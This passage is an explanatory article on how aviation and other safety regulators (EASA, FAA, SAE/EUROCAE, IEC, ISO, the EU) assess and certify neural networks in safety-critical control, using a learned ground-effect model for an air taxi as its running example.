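The engineers could try to make the network's mistakes less dangerous by having conventional software cap its correction at 10 percent of the aircraft's weight. The worst overestimate in the landing example would then produce an impact at 2.2 metres per second instead of 4.5. Landing gear can absorb that, so the failure might count as major and the network might drop to level C.

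Whether EASA would accept this is less certain. Conventional practice sometimes allows a lower level for a part when an independent part contains its failures, but EASA currently allows no reductions for items inside a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret this to mean that a network's level can't be lowered merely because the network is part of a larger system. The engineers would need to settle the classification with EASA before relying on the cap.

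Moving an approved network to another aircraft also requires new evidence. EASA expects the applicant to re-examine the operating domain, collect data for any differences and repeat much of the testing. O'Connell and colleagues found that a network from a lighter drone worked almost as well on a heavier one, but under this guidance the applicant would have to show this for each new aircraft.

### From guidance to European rules

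EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal sets general requirements for trustworthy AI, and EASA plans a second one to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, crews and air traffic. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and forbids safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change.

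In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the paper to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft would let a system drop one assurance level if it makes flying safer overall, unless its failure would be catastrophic. If the final text keeps this provision, a network that prevents hard landings might qualify, but the applicant would have to demonstrate the safety benefit.

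These rules also have to fit the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. For aircraft, the Act takes effect through aviation law, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and the basic aviation regulation. The resulting amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as managing critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

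### A shared standard, still in draft

Manufacturers want one procedure that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic accept, as they already accept a common standard for conventional software. The SAE and EUROCAE committee, formed in 2019, is writing one under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, restricts it in three ways:

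- Developers must train the model offline on examples with known answers.
- The model must not change after installation.
- Nobody may use the standard if the hazard analysis puts the component above level C.

The ground-effect network meets the first two conditions because its engineers calculate the true force from flight recordings and then freeze the weights. A walking policy trained by trial and error inside a learned model does not meet the first condition. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue.

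Progress has been slow. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as unfinished that month. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the members, who include regulators, had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

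The draft treats an installed trained model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But the same presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds and accepting some error. The two positions are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its error limits. The air taxi's safety then depends on whether those limits are right for the controller. The races simulated by Jank and colleagues showed that a more accurate model can make a vehicle harder to control.

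### The American route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead of general rules. Its 2024 roadmap, as summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues, recommends starting with less critical functions and gaining experience in low-risk settings such as experimental aircraft and drones. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which change in service, and will consider learned systems first.

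In one early case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace replaces a slower conventional algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because a mistake would do little harm, which put it at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. This is a precedent for approving a neural network, but a weak one for the air taxi, because no pilot would check each thrust correction.

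The FAA also worries that the draft standard pays too much attention to how developers build a model and too little to the model they install. It has told manufacturers that it wants evidence about these properties of the finished model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the modelling data
- its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
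- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The sensitivity requirement could be especially useful for a dynamics model, because a test that records the direction of the response as well as its size can reveal a reversed sign, as in the insulin models that Namazi and Shakeri examined. The FAA does not mention direction in its description, so the applicant would have to add it to the test.

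### Factories, roads and nuclear plants

Outside aviation, many industries start from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 4 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The 2010 edition lists the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and a developer who uses such a technique has to justify it to the assessor. Because the entry concerns only fault correction, it does not ban neural networks in general or directly cover a network that predicts how a robot arm moves.

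ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second class needs additional methods to establish the necessary properties, and no known methods are enough for the third. A small network with a proven error bound might belong in the second class, while a large video model would be much harder to place there. The report only gives guidance, but ISO and IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

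For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements the existing standards on faults and on poor performance without a fault. Poor performance without a fault matters for learned models because a network can mispredict a skid while every component works as designed. The developer must use evidence about data, training and testing to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will require an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Machines with such behaviour must not act outside their defined task and space. The motorised arm with a separate brake monitor would probably avoid the extra assessment, because the monitor performs the safety function and uses no machine learning. It is less clear from the wording whether the requirement covers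 a safety component whose network stopped learning before sale.

In 2024, nuclear regulators in the US, the UK and Canada jointly published principles for using AI. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* recommends judging an application by how serious the consequences of failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. By these criteria, a learned reactor model that helps an operator plan maintenance needs much less evidence than the same model would if it moved the control rods.

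### The National Academies study

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, gives reasons for caution about common safeguards. In its discussion of factory robots, it notes that human supervision breaks down as tasks become more complex and one person watches more robots. Guardrails from control theory can constrain a learned controller, but most robot problems are too complex for them. Making a robot's behaviour understandable doesn't necessarily make it safe.

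The study also gives an example of how narrow an operating domain can be. A drone trained by reinforcement learning beat a Swiss racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after small changes to the track. The first result would not have justified approving the drone for racing in general.

Its main example of a fatal error is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's vision system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, which delayed braking. Because this was a perception failure, the case supports strict testing of learned components but provides little evidence of how often learned dynamics models cause accidents.

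### Do regulators require an interpretable model?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the strictest position. In the Halldale article it calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The official texts demand less:

| Text | What it asks about understanding the model | Other evidence it accepts |
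|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators, and for users where relevant | Monitoring and a conventional backup for part of the gap |
| Draft ARP6983 / ED-324 | The committee lists poor explainability as a concern | Evidence about data, training and performance |
| FAA roadmap | People must be able to understand or oversee decisions | Measured properties of the finished model |
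| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Users must be able to interpret the output | Separate duties on data, records, accuracy and human oversight |

EASA wants explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs and to help find bias and unintended behaviour. It acknowledges that its process may not make a complex network's inner workings clear enough. In that case, a monitor can watch the output and hand control to a traditional backup system. EASA limits this exception to gaps in explainability and learning assurance, so a backup cannot replace the safety assessment. In a more recent paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

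These texts let the applicant decide which explanation is good enough, and none requires a person to be able to interpret a network's weights. EASA's suggested methods, such as highlighting the parts of an image that influenced an output, mostly suit vision networks. The air taxi's engineers might instead submit SHAP values, which can assign importance to an input that the network ignores. A systematic test of how the predicted force changes with height and thrust would be easier for the authority to check.

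### Rules written for other kinds of model

Regulators seldom address dynamics models specifically. Most of the uses listed in Waller's 2025 EASA slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, involve computer vision, such as spotting other aircraft or objects on a runway. One worked example in the concept paper predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend, but for air traffic management rather than flight control.

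The concept paper comes closest to addressing learned dynamics models in a short section on surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower simulations, and it names flight dynamics as one use. Applicants have to establish how accurate the original simulation is and account for the uncertainty the learned model adds, because that model is "another step away from reality". If an airflow simulation overestimates the extra lift by 4 percent and a network overestimates the simulation's result by 3 percent, the network's estimate is about 7 percent too high, but tests against the simulation alone would show only the 3 percent error.

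Other parts of the guidance fit dynamics models less well. EASA classifies AI systems by their relationship with a human user, but the user of a dynamics model is usually another program. The guidance also bans learning in service, and it is unclear whether the ban covers Neural-Fly, which keeps its network fixed but updates a few wind coefficients throughout the flight. A regulator could reasonably allow this because conventional adaptive controllers do much the same, but could also treat the coefficients as part of a model that is still learning.

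*Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, by Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues, describes a controller that might fit the present restrictions better. It uses a simple physical model to keep the machine within its limits and a learned model to improve performance. The safety case could then rest mainly on the physical model, if engineers can bound its error.

The requirement for representative data needs the most care. In the earlier cooling valve example, a network could learn the wrong sign for the valve's effect even from a log that represented normal operation perfectly. More of the same data would satisfy an inspector who checked only whether the data matched normal use. Planned tests of the valve would make the data less typical of normal operation but more useful for control.
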